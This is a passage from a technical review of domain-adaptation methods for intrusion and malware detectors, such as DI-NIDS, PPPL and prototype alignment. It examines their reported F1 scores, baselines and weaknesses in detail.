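Two-dimensional plots of the flows show the two datasets clearly apart before the adversarial step and much closer together after it. The plots do not show whether benign flows from one dataset moved close to benign flows from the other.

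### Results in both directions

Layeghy and colleagues tested the full system and its parts separately. The plain network in the table is similar to the extractor and label classifier without a discriminator, and the standalone one-class SVM uses the original 43 fields. The scores are F1, in per cent.

| Model | CIC-2018 to UNSW-NB15 | UNSW-NB15 to CIC-2018 | Within CIC-2018 | Within UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
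| Plain network | 3.09 | 30.79 | 97.72 | 92.24 |
| Adversarial training alone | 17.31 | 61.94 | 97.81 | 93.38 |
| One-class SVM alone | 86.15 | 15.74 | 92.97 | 98.28 |
| DI-NIDS (both combined) | 85.79 | 93.29 | 93.23 | 98.68 |

The discriminator raised the plain network's score by 14 points in one direction and 31 in the other. The plain network had scored very poorly without it, like the unadapted detectors in the earlier cross-dataset tests, so these gains are an improvement, but 17% is still a poor score.

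The one-class SVM has the opposite pattern, scoring high on UNSW-NB15 and low on CIC-2018. Testing only the transfer from CIC-2018 to UNSW-NB15 would make the adversarial step look useless, since DI-NIDS scored 0.36 points below the one-class SVM alone. In the transfer from UNSW-NB15 to CIC-2018, the same step appears to add 78 points.

One likely cause is the variety of traffic in the source dataset. CIC-2018 is much larger than UNSW-NB15, so its normal traffic may cover most of what is normal in UNSW-NB15. A model trained on the narrower UNSW-NB15 traffic would then treat much of CIC-2018 as unfamiliar, so aligning the two sets of features would help most when adapting from UNSW-NB15 to CIC-2018.

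The share of attacks in each dataset also affects the comparison for the supervised models. A detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 40% of benign flows would have an attack-class F1 of about 17% on UNSW-NB15 and about 40% on CIC-2018, where attacks are three times as common. Part of the rise from 17.31% to 61.94% can therefore be explained by the higher share of attacks, without better transfer.

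Because of the asymmetry, an operator can infer little from a good result between two public datasets about how well adaptation will work on a third network. The operator would need target labels to find out which of the two directions the new network resembles.

### Which class the F1 score measures

The highest scores in the table depend on which class counts as positive, which Layeghy and colleagues do not specify. Benign flows make up 96.02% of UNSW-NB15 and 88.05% of CIC-2018. The table shows what a detector that never raises an alarm would score, in per cent, under four common ways of computing F1.

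| How F1 is computed | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is the positive class | 0 | 0 |
| Benign is the positive class | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| Average of the two classes (macro) | 49.0 | 46.8 |
| Average weighted by class size | 94.1 | 82.5 |

If benign traffic is the positive class, DI-NIDS scored below this useless detector in both directions, with 85.79% against 98.0% on UNSW-NB15 and 93.29% against 93.6% on CIC-2018.

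Papers on intrusion detection normally treat the attack class as positive. *Generalizing intrusion detection for heterogeneous networks* (2022) states this explicitly. According to *Decision-forest voting scheme for classification of rare classes in network intrusion detection* (2021), researchers usually report scores only for the rare class, because performance on the majority class is often uninformative.

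The supervised models in Layeghy and colleagues' comparison almost certainly follow that convention. The plain network scored 92.24% when they trained and tested it on UNSW-NB15. If that were a benign-class score, it would be lower than the score of a model that labels all traffic benign, which is hard to believe of a network trained on labelled attacks from the same dataset.

Within a single dataset, both one-class models, the one-class SVM and DI-NIDS, scored within one point of a detector that never raises an alarm, on both UNSW-NB15 and CIC-2018. If the 98.68% for DI-NIDS on UNSW-NB15 is an attack-class score, it misclassified only about one flow in 950. A Random Forest trained on labelled attacks scored 92.17% and misclassified about one in 160. A model of normal traffic could in principle be that much better, but it would be surprising.

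A mix-up in the class codes could explain the pattern. In the formula that Layeghy and colleagues give, the one-class SVM returns +1 for normal flows and −1 for outliers. Common software computes F1 for the class coded 1 by default, which here would be the normal flows. However, they may have converted the codes before scoring.

The rows of the results table are comparable only if their F1 scores are for the same class. The class shares allow a rough conversion between attack-class and benign-class F1, assuming that the test data kept the proportions of the full datasets. The conversion gives a range, because different mixtures of missed attacks and false alarms can produce the same F1. In the table, the middle two columns assume that adversarial training alone has an attack-class score, and the last two assume that DI-NIDS has a benign-class score. All figures are percentages.

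| Direction | Adversarial training alone, attack-class F1 (reported) | Equivalent benign-class F1 | DI-NIDS, benign-class F1 (reported) | Equivalent attack-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-2018 to UNSW-NB15 | 17.31 | 75–98 | 85.79 | 0–25 |
| UNSW-NB15 to CIC-2018 | 61.94 | 91–96 | 93.29 | 0–68 |

On a common scale, adversarial training with its ordinary label classifier might then match or beat DI-NIDS in both directions, and the results would no longer support replacing the classifier. If all the scores are for the attack class, DI-NIDS did remarkably well, since it would have misclassified fewer than 2% of CIC-2018's flows without any labels from that network.

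Under either reading, the adversarial step made normal traffic from another network look normal to the model. When Layeghy and colleagues trained the one-class SVM on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on CIC-2018, it scored 15.74%. If that is a benign-class score, the model wrongly flagged about nine in ten benign flows. With the adversarial features, the false alarm rate fell to between 1% and 13%. The benign-class score cannot show whether the adversarial step also made attacks from another network look normal.

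Layeghy and colleagues also compare DI-NIDS with the Energy-based Flow Classifier, another model of benign traffic, by how much each one's score drops when it is moved to a new network. DI-NIDS lost 6.4 points on average and the other classifier lost 19.3, but these figures come from different datasets. The comparison also has the same weakness as before, because a detector that never raises an alarm has an average loss of zero on the benign-class scale. It loses 4.3 points in one direction of transfer and gains 4.3 in the other.

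*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) gives an example of the opposite case, in which attacks are the majority. A classifier with an F1 of 0.999 wrongly flagged 131 of 635 benign records, a false alarm rate of 20.6%. These errors barely lowered the F1 because the classifier had also correctly flagged more than 80,000 attacks, judging by its scores. Publishing the four counts behind the scores (attacks caught, attacks missed, false alarms and benign flows passed) would make such errors visible. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) records them for every test set, along with attack-class, macro and weighted F1. The same counts for DI-NIDS would settle the question.

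### When the source has attacks that the target lacks

A large public dataset covers many attack types, but only a few of them may occur on a network of cameras and sensors. Plain adversarial training still pushes the target's features toward those of the whole source, so some of the target's benign flows may be placed near attacks that never occurred in the target. Partial domain adaptation gives less weight to source samples that have no counterpart in the target.

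One version, weighted adversarial networks, uses two discriminators. The first estimates the probability that each source flow came from the source rather than the target. A high probability means that few target flows resemble it, so the flow's weight is one minus that probability, rescaled so that the weights average 1. Suppose half the source flows belong to types shared with the target and get a probability of 0.5, while the other half belong to types missing from the target and get 0.95. The raw weights are 0.5 and 0.05, which rescale to 1.82 and 0.18. The second discriminator is then used for the usual adversarial training, with flows of the missing types counting a tenth as much as those of the shared types.

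Fan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Intrusion Detection Framework for IoT Using Partial Domain Adaptation*, adapted an intrusion detector from the labelled CICIDS2017 data to an unlabelled dataset of Internet of Things traffic. They report good detection, including of attacks unknown in the target domain.

Layeghy and colleagues report that when Fan and colleagues compared the method with a plain domain-adversarial network, it did only about as well. The comparison used benign traffic and one specific attack type. If that attack type appeared in both the source and target data, there was no surplus class to discount, so similar results would be expected. A comparison with many surplus attack types would test the weighting more fairly. Layeghy and colleagues also object that the experiments covered selected attack classes rather than whole datasets, and only one direction of transfer.

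Weighting does not solve the problem of new attack types and could make it worse. If the target's attacks resemble nothing in the source, the source's attacks also resemble nothing in the target and get low weights. The weighted source is then mostly benign traffic, so the adversarial loss pulls the new attacks towards benign traffic.

### How well plain adversarial training does elsewhere

More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues also measured the plain method on connected-device traffic in *A Domain Adaptation Network Intrusion Detection Algorithm based on Class-Balanced Knowledge Transfer*. They started from a domain-adversarial network and added components one at a time. They merged all attacks into one class and used no target labels. The scores are F1 percentages.

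| Version | UNSW-NB15 to ToN-IoT | NSL-KDD to BoT-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial network alone | 55.28 | 58.66 |
| With class balancing | 86.47 | 80.79 |
| With finer alignment of the classes | 83.27 | 81.48 |
| With both | 89.73 | 84.10 |

The class-balancing component enlarges the source data using a GAN with two generators, one for benign flows and one for attacks. It also keeps only the target flows that a classifier labels with high confidence, so its gain of 22 to 31 points is not due to balancing alone.

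*A Domain Adaptive IoT Intrusion Detection Algorithm Based on AEC-GAT Feature Extraction*, by Wang, Fan and colleagues from the same group, helps to put the 55% and 59% in context because it reports precision and recall as well as F1 for the same two transfers. On ToN-IoT, three of its comparison methods have a precision of 0.495, a recall of 0.703 and an F1 of 0.581. A detector that gives every flow the same label would get almost exactly these scores, as weighted averages, if 70% of the flows had that label. On BoT-IoT, one method has a precision of 0.250, a recall of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.333, which fits the same kind of detector on evenly split data.

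The two papers report the same F1 scores for the comparison method GGA on both transfers, 79.0% and 75.7%, so they probably used the same test data and scoring. If so, the plain domain-adversarial network did slightly worse on ToN-IoT than a detector that always gives the same answer, at 55% against 58%. On BoT-IoT it did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 50%.

Wang, Fan and colleagues also measured how much each part of their detector contributes. The detector extracts features with an autoencoder, which compresses each record, and a graph network, which models how the fields depend on one another. Removing this feature extraction lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points across three transfers, while replacing the separate discriminators for each class with a single one lowered it by 4 to 5 points. The choice of features therefore mattered more than the design of the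 adversarial part.

Wang, Fan and colleagues then tested the detector on data from industrial control systems, using ordinary network traffic as the source. Accuracy was 79.7% on a water storage tank and 82.1% on a gas pipeline, but they gave no source-only score for either. It is also unclear whether the method avoids target labels entirely. Before building a graph of the input fields for each domain, it ranks the fields by their correlation with the labels, and the researchers do not explain how they ranked the target's fields without labels.

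## Matching attack to attack: pseudo-labels and class-aware alignment

A single discriminator compares all source traffic with all target traffic, so training can fool it while placing the new attacks among harmless flows. Class-aware alignment instead pulls the target's attacks towards the source's attacks and the target's benign flows towards the source's benign flows. Done correctly, this would prevent the mismatch, and a difference in the proportion of attacks between source and target would no longer matter, because each class is aligned separately.

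Matching source attacks to target attacks is difficult because the target flows are unlabelled. Training therefore relies on pseudo-labels, which are guesses about which target flows are attacks. These guesses usually come from the classifier being adapted.

Many class-aware methods also use prototypes, which are single points that each represent a class, usually the average of its features. If the benign prototype lies at (1, 1) and the attack prototype at (5, 4), a target flow at (2, 3) has a squared distance of 5 to the benign prototype and 10 to the attack prototype, so its pseudo-label is "benign". *Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) lists other uses. Some methods pull the two domains' prototypes for a class together, some pull individual target samples towards the source prototypes, and some give the prototypes to a discriminator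 as extra input.

### How a wrong pseudo-label reinforces itself

Suppose the classifier gives a flow from a new attack a 0.7 probability of being benign. The pseudo-label is then "benign", and training on it raises that probability. If each update moves the classifier's raw score by the slope of the cross-entropy loss, the probability reaches 0.8 after two updates and passes 0.9 after eight. The loss does not correct the error, because the label came from the same model.

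The error also spreads to similar flows, because an update that makes one flow of the new attack look more benign does the same to its neighbours, which are then more likely to get the same wrong label in the next round. Prototypes can drift in the same way. With a single feature, a benign prototype at 0 and an attack prototype at 10, the boundary lies at 5. If a fifth of the flows labelled benign are really new attacks at 4, the benign prototype moves to 0.8 and the boundary to 5.4. Attack flows at 5.2, previously classified correctly, are now classified as benign.

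When attacks are rare, pseudo-labels can be accurate overall and still be mostly wrong about attacks. Suppose 220 of 10,000 target flows are new attacks, and the classifier detects a fifth of them and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows. Then 97.3% of the pseudo-labels are correct, but 176 of the 220 attacks are labelled "benign", and 98 of the 142 flows labelled "attack" are benign.

A bias towards the common class can look like an improvement. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares two ways of assigning pseudo-labels with a model whose encoder and decoder can each supply a label. Choosing between them for each flow gave slightly higher accuracy before adaptation than using the same one for all flows, but using the same one did better overall. According to the paper, the flow-by-flow choice probably had higher accuracy at first because it favoured normal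 traffic, which made up about 70% of the data.

### Six transfers inside one dataset

Hashemi, Keller and Tizpaz-Niari (2022), in *Detecting Unseen Anomalies in Network Systems by Leveraging Neural Networks*, built a method around this problem and compared it with three others. They split CICIDS2017 into three domains with different attacks:

- Domain A has password guessing against two kinds of login service. Attacks make up 2.2% of its 573,544 samples.
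- Domain B has four denial-of-service tools and Heartbleed, with 18.2% attacks in 685,241 samples.
- Domain C has web attacks and infiltration, with 2.7% attacks in 462,031 samples.

Each of the three domains served as the source for each of the others, giving six tasks. All three come from the same testbed, so the attacks differ between domains far more than the network does. A sample is 20 consecutive packets between the same two addresses, with 29 features per packet taken from the headers, timing and direction. The classifier is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units.

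The comparison included CDAN, the adversarial method whose discriminator also receives the predicted class. The contrastive adaptation network (CAN) clusters the target samples, gives each cluster a pseudo-label, and trains without a discriminator to bring samples of the same class together across domains and push different classes apart. MixMatch comes from semi-supervised learning, where labelled and unlabelled data normally share a distribution. It predicts a label for each unlabelled sample from several perturbed copies, sharpens the prediction, and trains on blends of pairs of samples. The fourth method, proportional progressive pseudo-labelling (PPPL), is Hashemi and colleagues' own.

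The table gives F1 scores. Its last column, the score for flagging every sample, follows from the attack shares.

| Task | Source-only | CDAN | CAN | MixMatch | PPPL | (flag everything) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.662 | 0.000 | 0.967 | 0.308 |
| A to C | 0.215 | 0.004 | 0.169 | 0.000 | 0.634 | 0.053 |
| B to A | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.123 | 0.000 | 0.821 | 0.043 |
| B to C | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 0.708 | 0.661 | 0.053 |
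| C to A | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.818 | 0.043 |
| C to B | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.650 | 0.956 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.068 | 0.009 | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.810 | 0.135 |

On average, the source-only model scored lower than a model that flags everything. In the transfer from A to B, it could have caught at most about 16% of the denial-of-service samples, and only about 3% if it raised no false alarms.

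CAN and MixMatch were both more erratic than their averages suggest. MixMatch scored zero on four tasks but beat every other method, including PPPL, on the transfer from B to C. An operator without target labels would not know which kind of task they had. PPPL's average F1 of 0.810 is more than three times the 0.226 it is compared with. Hashemi and colleagues describe this lead as an improvement of 58.4%, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

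### Why CDAN did worse than no adaptation

CDAN showed negative transfer, meaning that adaptation left the detector worse than the source-only model. It scored lower on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, from C to B, the score rose from 0.016 to 0.025, but both values are too low to be useful. More than half of the drop in the average comes from the A to C task, the only one where what the source-only model had learned carried over.

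Hashemi and colleagues suggest several causes. Researchers designed most of these methods for images, and nothing in adversarial training prevents the features of one target class from aligning with those of the other class in the source. Adversarial methods are also hard to train and have many settings, which an operator cannot tune without labelled target data. This tuning problem matters more in deployment than in this table, because Hashemi and colleagues tried several settings for each baseline and reported the best result.

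Label shift, the difference in attack shares between domains, may also contribute, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Domains A and C have nearly the same share of attacks, so a detector with matched features could still reach an F1 of about 0.90 between them despite label shift. CDAN scored 0.004 in one direction and 0.000 in the other.

Wrong alignment fits these two scores better. CDAN's discriminator uses the classifier's predictions, and in the transfer from C to A the source-only model labelled at least three quarters of the new attacks as benign. The discriminator then compares those attacks with the source's benign traffic, and the extractor learns to make them look alike. This would be the self-reinforcing error described above, now acting through a discriminator. Hashemi and colleagues did not measure where the attacks ended up, so training may simply have failed.

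They also left out the plain domain-adversarial network because CDAN had already beaten it on images. That ranking may not hold for network traffic. Wang, Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of about 55% on ToN-IoT and 59% on BoT-IoT for their plain domain-adversarial network, but 53% and 37% for CDAN on the same two transfers. The 37% is barely above the 33% that a classifier would probably score on BoT-IoT by always giving the same answer.

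### How PPPL works

PPPL has no discriminator and trains only the classifier. Training goes as follows.

1. The program trains the classifier on labelled source samples for six passes, with as many benign samples as attacks.
2. The classifier scores every target sample. It has one output for "benign" and one for "attack", and the larger one sets the pseudo-label. The gap between the two outputs is the certainty score.
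3. Within each pseudo-label, the program ranks samples by certainty and keeps only the top ones, 12% in the first round and two points more in every later round. The most certain sample gets a weight of 1, and the weights fall to about 0.2 for the last sample kept.
4. The program compares the share of samples labelled "attack" with an assumed share. During the first 30 rounds, it moves the least certain samples of the over-represented class to the other class. After that, it leaves the surplus out of training.
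5. The classifier trains on the weighted target samples and on a random selection of source samples with a weight of 1. The program returns to step 2 and stops after 45 rounds, by which time step 3 keeps everything.

From a group of 1,000 samples with the same pseudo-label, the first round keeps 120. The sixtieth of these has a weight of 0.33. The source samples are included to keep the classifier from overfitting to the few target samples selected in the early rounds.

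The loss is the weighted squared distance between the classifier's two outputs and the label, written as (1, 0) for benign or (0, 1) for attack. Hashemi and colleagues chose it over cross-entropy because softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the outputs. Outputs of (1, 100) and (200, 299) give identical probabilities, so source and target samples with the same label could have very different outputs. Squared error pulls both toward the same point. They argue that a discriminator given these outputs could then no longer separate the domains, which makes PPPL a form of class-aware alignment at the last layer.

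Three preliminary experiments support the schedule. When Hashemi and colleagues used the true labels to keep only correct pseudo-labels, target F1 kept rising over the first few epochs (passes through the data), so each correct label helped the classifier label neighbouring samples correctly. Among target samples labelled benign, less certain labels were generally more likely to be wrong. In the transfer from B to C, adding a batch of wrong pseudo-labels in the first epoch instead of the tenth lowered the final F1 by almost 8%.

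Besides removing errors, step 4 probably supplies most of the correct attack labels in the early rounds, since the source-only models missed most of the attacks in domain B. For example, if 10,000 target samples have an assumed attack share of 18.2% and the classifier labels only 300 as attacks, the program relabels the 1,520 least certain "benign" samples as attacks. This works if the classifier is less certain about new attacks it labels benign than about ordinary benign traffic. Hashemi and colleagues did not report PPPL with any one step removed, so how much each step contributes is unknown.

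### When the share of attacks is wrong or unknown

The score of 0.810 depends on knowing the true share of attacks in the target. An operator rarely knows this number, and it gives the method a small amount of label information that the other methods did not get. Hashemi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with worse information.

In one set of runs, the assumed share was off by 10% to 70% of its true value. A 70% error on domain B means assuming 5.5% or 30.9% attacks instead of 18.2%. In another set, PPPL had no outside information. It started from the source's share and updated this after each round with

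new share = (1 − w) × old share + w × share the classifier currently predicts.

A small w keeps the estimate near the source's share, and a large w moves it toward the classifier's predictions. Hashemi and colleagues trained one model with w = 0.1 and one with w = 0.7, then either averaged their outputs or selected one model. To select a model, they added 20 levels of random noise to the source data and kept the one with the higher sum of F1 scores on the noisy data.

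| Task | Share exact | Share wrong by 70% | Share unknown, two models averaged | Share unknown, one model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.888 | 0.969 |
| A to C | 0.634 | 0.588 | 0.612 | 0.611 |
| B to A | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.569 | 0.785 |
| B to C | 0.661 | 0.671 | 0.499 | 0.328 |
| C to A | 0.818 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.773 |
| C to B | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.698 | 0.737 |

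A 70% error in the assumed share lowers performance by only 3 points on average, and nearly all of the loss occurs in the transfers between A and C. The assumed share only affects which samples the classifier trains on, so the finished classifier can still flag a different share.

Not knowing the share hurts performance more, and performance depends heavily on w. In the transfer from C to A, F1 was 0.773 with w = 0.1 and 0.300 with w = 0.7. From B to A, it was 0.278 with w = 0.1 and 0.785 with w = 0.7. The noise test picked the better model on four tasks, and the two models tied on another. It picked the worse model from B to C, which lowered F1 by 0.35. Perfect selection would have averaged 0.794, so most of PPPL's loss when the share is unknown comes from being unable to choose w. The test also relies on the loose assumption that a model robust to noise on old attacks will be good at finding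 new ones.

Three further tests used other datasets and different features. CDAN and CAN were not part of them.

| Source attack | Target attack | Source-only | MixMatch | PPPL, share known | PPPL, share unknown (averaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | Ransomware | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.689 | 0.596 |
| Injection | Backdoor | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.957 | 0.458 |
| Shellcode and analysis | Worms, backdoors, denial of service | 0.488 | 0.438 | 0.682 | 0.681 |

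The first two rows come from a version of ToN-IoT with 77 features and the last from UNSW-NB15 with eight. In the injection test, attacks made up 2% of the source and 9% of the target. PPPL still scored 0.957 when the assumed attack share was off by 70%, but it scored less than half that when it started from the source's share. The ransomware test is in a way more worrying, because the source and target shares were equal, so PPPL started from the correct share and still lost 9 points, presumably because the classifier's mistakes skewed the updates.

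In all these results, the attacks are new to the source labels but present in the unlabelled training data. Hashemi and colleagues scored PPPL on the target domain it had adapted to and describe no held-out part of it. PPPL can therefore help an organisation find an attack in traffic it has already recorded, which is useful in an investigation. The results do not show that PPPL would catch the first flows of an attack as they arrive. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot train on live traffic, and they expect it to fail on brief bursts of unusual but harmless traffic.

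### Prototypes and pseudo-labels alongside a discriminator

Two detectors from Wang's group, published in 2025 and 2026, keep the discriminator and add class information to it. The complete detector by Wang, Liu and colleagues reached an F1 of 89.73% when adapted from UNSW-NB15 to ToN-IoT and 84.10% from NSL-KDD to BoT-IoT, 8 to 11 points above the best of eight other methods.

A classifier trained on class-balanced source data first assigns the pseudo-labels. It accepts a label only when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold that depends on how many target samples of that class it has already accepted. As published, the formula gives a threshold of 0.30 for a class with no accepted samples, 0.55 for one and 0.68 for three. With two classes, the higher probability is never below 0.5, so the rule accepts any prediction for a class with no accepted samples. After more than three accepted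 samples, the threshold stays at almost exactly 0.70, which is not demanding.

The method then uses the accepted samples in three kinds of alignment. The first compares how features depend on each other within each class, as measured by copula entropy. The second compares the relative positions of the class prototypes. Each prototype is an average of its class's features, weighted by the classifier's confidence, and keeps 80% of its old position at each update. The third aligns the domains as a whole, using an ordinary discriminator with gradient reversal.

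The published formula for the prototype comparison always gives a loss of zero. It averages the vectors from each prototype to every other one, and each vector cancels with its reverse. For example, the vector from benign to attack cancels the one from attack to benign. The average is therefore zero in both domains, however many classes there are. The program that produced the results presumably computes something else, such as a separate comparison for each vector.

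Prototypes initialized from pseudo-labels gave an F1 of 89.73% on ToN-IoT and 84.10% on BoT-IoT, against 82.85% and 81.87% with random initialization. On ToN-IoT, the detector scored 86.47% with class balancing and no prototypes, which is better than its score with randomly initialized ones. Aligning to badly placed prototypes can evidently reduce performance.

Wang, Fan and colleagues use one discriminator per class. The classifier predicts a class for each sample, and only that class's discriminator receives it. Each discriminator has a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d measures how far apart the source and target features of the class are. Classes that match well therefore get more adversarial training and poorly matched ones get less, to avoid forcing together features that do not belong together. Their detector had an F1 of 0.892 when adapted from NSL-KDD to BoT-IoT, 0.891 from UNSW-NB15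 to ToN-IoT and 0.821 from CICIDS2017 to BoT-IoT.

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran the adversarial network without the pseudo-label components, and Wang, Fan and colleagues replaced several discriminators with one, which lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Neither group ran its full detector with the adversarial term switched off, which would be the most useful comparison. Adding class information to a discriminator clearly helps on these datasets, but whether the discriminator improves on class information alone is an open question, raised by PPPL's results without one.

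Chizari and colleagues' benchmark, in which the models also had some target labels, included a prototype-matching graph network. With CICIDS2017 as the source and 10,000 labelled target flows, they found that it scored 0.006 lower in macro-F1 than a model trained on the target labels alone. The difference is tiny but consistent over 20 random seeds, so inferring labels for the remaining flows gains little when that many are already labelled.

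### Matching clusters between industrial plants

Clustering is another way to find class-like structure without target labels. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* applies it to a gas pipeline and a water storage tank. In each of its four tasks, the source and target differ in both plant and attack. In one, both domains include normal traffic, but the source attack is denial of service on the gas system and the target attack is falsified sensor readings on the water system.

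After principal component analysis reduces both datasets to the same number of dimensions, K-medoids clustering groups each plant's records separately. The medoid that represents each cluster is the actual record with the smallest total distance to the others, so a few extreme values shift it less than they would an average. Without using a discriminator, the method then pairs each target cluster with the most similar source cluster, learns a projection that brings paired records closer together, and trains a classifier on the projected source data.

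The F1 scores were 0.86, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.80, compared with 0.41, 0.51, 0.46 and 0.48 for the best unadapted classifier on each task. But the baselines were weak. Their accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 on a two-class problem, and if half the target records were attacks, flagging every record would score an F1 of 0.67. The paper does not give the class shares or compare the method with another adaptation method. It does test the clustering step separately, by running three kinds of classifier with and without it ten times each on two of the tasks. Clustering improved accuracy by up to 26%.

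A second paper by the same author, Luyao Wang's *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), describes a different method for the same four tasks but does not add independent support. The method trains a neural network with three losses, for source labels, for the distance between source and target medoids, and for uncertain predictions on the target. The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.843 and an average F1 of 0.838. Both figures equal the averages of the four results in the clustering paper, and the averages for all five baselines also match. Two different training procedures are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the numbers should count as one experiment, and it is unclear which method they belong to.

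The loss that penalizes uncertain predictions pushes the network to be confident about each target record, whether or not its answer is right, so it can lock in an early mistake just as a pseudo-label can.

### When the new attack has no counterpart

Class-aware alignment assumes that every target class has a matching class in the source. A truly new attack has none, but most of the matching rules above will still assign it to a source class.

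The medoid method pulls each target medoid towards the source medoids, with weights that depend on the squared distance to each. If the squared distances to two source medoids are 1 and 4, and the scale setting is 1, the nearer one gets 95% of the weight. If a new attack is far from both, at squared distances of 9 and 12, the nearer one still gets 95%, because the weights depend only on the difference between the squared distances. The pull is also stronger, since the loss grows with the squared distance. The method therefore pulls hardest on clusters that resemble nothing in the source, and if the nearest source medoid is benign, it pulls them towards benign traffic.

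Class discriminators reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the detector by Wang, Fan and colleagues, a new attack that the classifier labels benign goes to the benign discriminator, which pushes it towards the source's benign traffic. The weight 1/(1 + d) shrinks only when the whole class is badly matched, and a few new attacks among thousands of ordinary benign flows barely change d. Even if d reached 1, the weight would fall only to half.

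Open-set domain adaptation drops the assumption that the source and target have the same classes. In *Progressively Select and Reject Pseudo-labelled Samples for Open-Set Domain Adaptation* (2021), the target contains all the source's classes plus others, and the model should assign each target sample either to a known class or to a single "unknown" class. This is difficult because the source has no examples of the "unknown" class.

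*Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2018), which works on images, avoids this problem with adversarial training that needs no separate discriminator. The classifier has an extra "unknown" output and is trained to assign it a probability of 0.5 for every target sample, while the feature extractor is trained to increase the classifier's loss. That loss is 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and 1.204 at either 0.1 or 0.9, so the extractor can increase it equally by moving a sample towards the known classes or away from them. Target samples should then separate into known and unknown groups.

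Whether adversarial training moves a sample towards the known classes or away from them depends on the sample's initial "unknown" probability. If a new attack looks enough like benign traffic for that probability to start below 0.5, the easiest change for the extractor is to push the attack further towards the known classes. Training can separate samples that already differ somewhat from the known classes, but it has no information that would help it separate an attack that closely resembles benign traffic.

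Wu, Dai and colleagues (2023) brought the open-set idea to intrusion detection in *Open Set Dandelion Network for IoT Intrusion Detection*. The source is ordinary network traffic, the target is unlabelled traffic from connected devices, and the two have different features. The training program generates artificial "unknown" intrusions to teach the classifier that class, and it keeps each category compact and well separated from the others. Wu and colleagues report results 16.9% better than three earlier methods. How well the method handles a real new attack depends on how closely the generated intrusions resemble it.

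In security, unlike in image recognition, an operator can treat every flow classed as "unknown" as an alarm, which suits new attacks. But a new backup program or video service is also missing from the source data, so its traffic would set off alarms until someone labelled it.

PPPL assumes that benign traffic in the target resembles benign traffic in the source, so that the samples it classifies as benign with the least certainty are mostly attacks. The new attack does not have to resemble an old one. This assumption was reasonable in Hashemi and colleagues' tests, because all nine transfers stayed within one dataset and the benign traffic on both sides came from the same testbed. On a different network, much of the benign traffic would also look unfamiliar, and the relabelling step could mislabel it as attacks. Mislabelling would also occur if the target contained no attacks. With an assumed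 attack share of 2.2%, PPPL would label up to 220 of every 10,000 benign samples as attacks during its first 30 rounds.

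## Adapting malware detectors to new families

Malware detectors read program files, which, unlike network traffic, are the same on every network. This removes one major source of mismatch between source and target. The remaining mismatch comes from change over time, called concept drift, as new malware families appear and malware writers rewrite old ones to evade detection. *HYDRA* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which commercial detectors' detection rates fell from nearly 100% to below 80%, and in some cases 60%, within three months. A research detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months.

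### The monthly update

Operators update their detectors regularly, often monthly. They collect a month's new programs, analysts label some of them, and the updated detector then classifies the next month's programs. Labelling is the bottleneck, because analysts must take a program's code apart by hand or watch it run in an isolated machine. A fair test must follow the same order, so a detector updated with July's labels is tested on programs from August.

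The two usual ways to use the new labels are to train a fresh model on them and to fine-tune an existing one. Li and colleagues found in a study of Windows malware that neither works well when labels are few. They suspect that neural networks learn shortcuts that stop working when malware changes. For example, many malicious files are packed, meaning that their real code is compressed or encrypted. Once disassembled, such a file consists mostly of instructions that reserve storage space. A model trained on many packed samples may treat those instructions as the sign of malware. It would then miss unpacked malware and flag harmless packed programs.

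### From program to graph

Li and colleagues represent each program as a control-flow graph, a map of the paths it can take when it runs. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions with no jumps in or out except at its ends, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. A block that checks whether a file exists might have one edge to a block that opens the file and another to a block that looks for the next file.

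The detector turns the graph into features in three stages. It first replaces text strings and long addresses with standard markers, since these vary from sample to sample. PalmTree, a language model pretrained on assembly code, then converts each instruction into a list of numbers, and each block gets the average of its instructions. Finally, a graph neural network with three layers combines the blocks. Each layer adds the numbers of a block's neighbours to the block's own and passes the sum through a small network. If a block holds (1, 0) and its two neighbours hold (0, 2) and (1, 1), the sum is (2, 3). After three layers, a block's numbers also reflect code up to three jumps away. The network then pools all the blocks and outputs 256 features for the whole program.

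Processing large programs is slow. For a program with 17,564 blocks, extracting the graph took 2.8 seconds and encoding its instructions took 3.4 minutes. Training the detector on 7,907 source samples and 200 target samples took 13.5 minutes.

The rest of the method is the adversarial training with inverted labels described earlier. The adversarial loss has a weight of 0.1, and in most experiments so does the label loss on the new samples. Li and colleagues chose the low label weight because source labels are more plentiful.

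The labelled new samples are the only target data used in training. With 20 such samples, a discriminator with about 132,000 weights could easily memorise them all. The method may still work because benign programs look much the same in both domains, as the experiments below show.

### One family held out at a time

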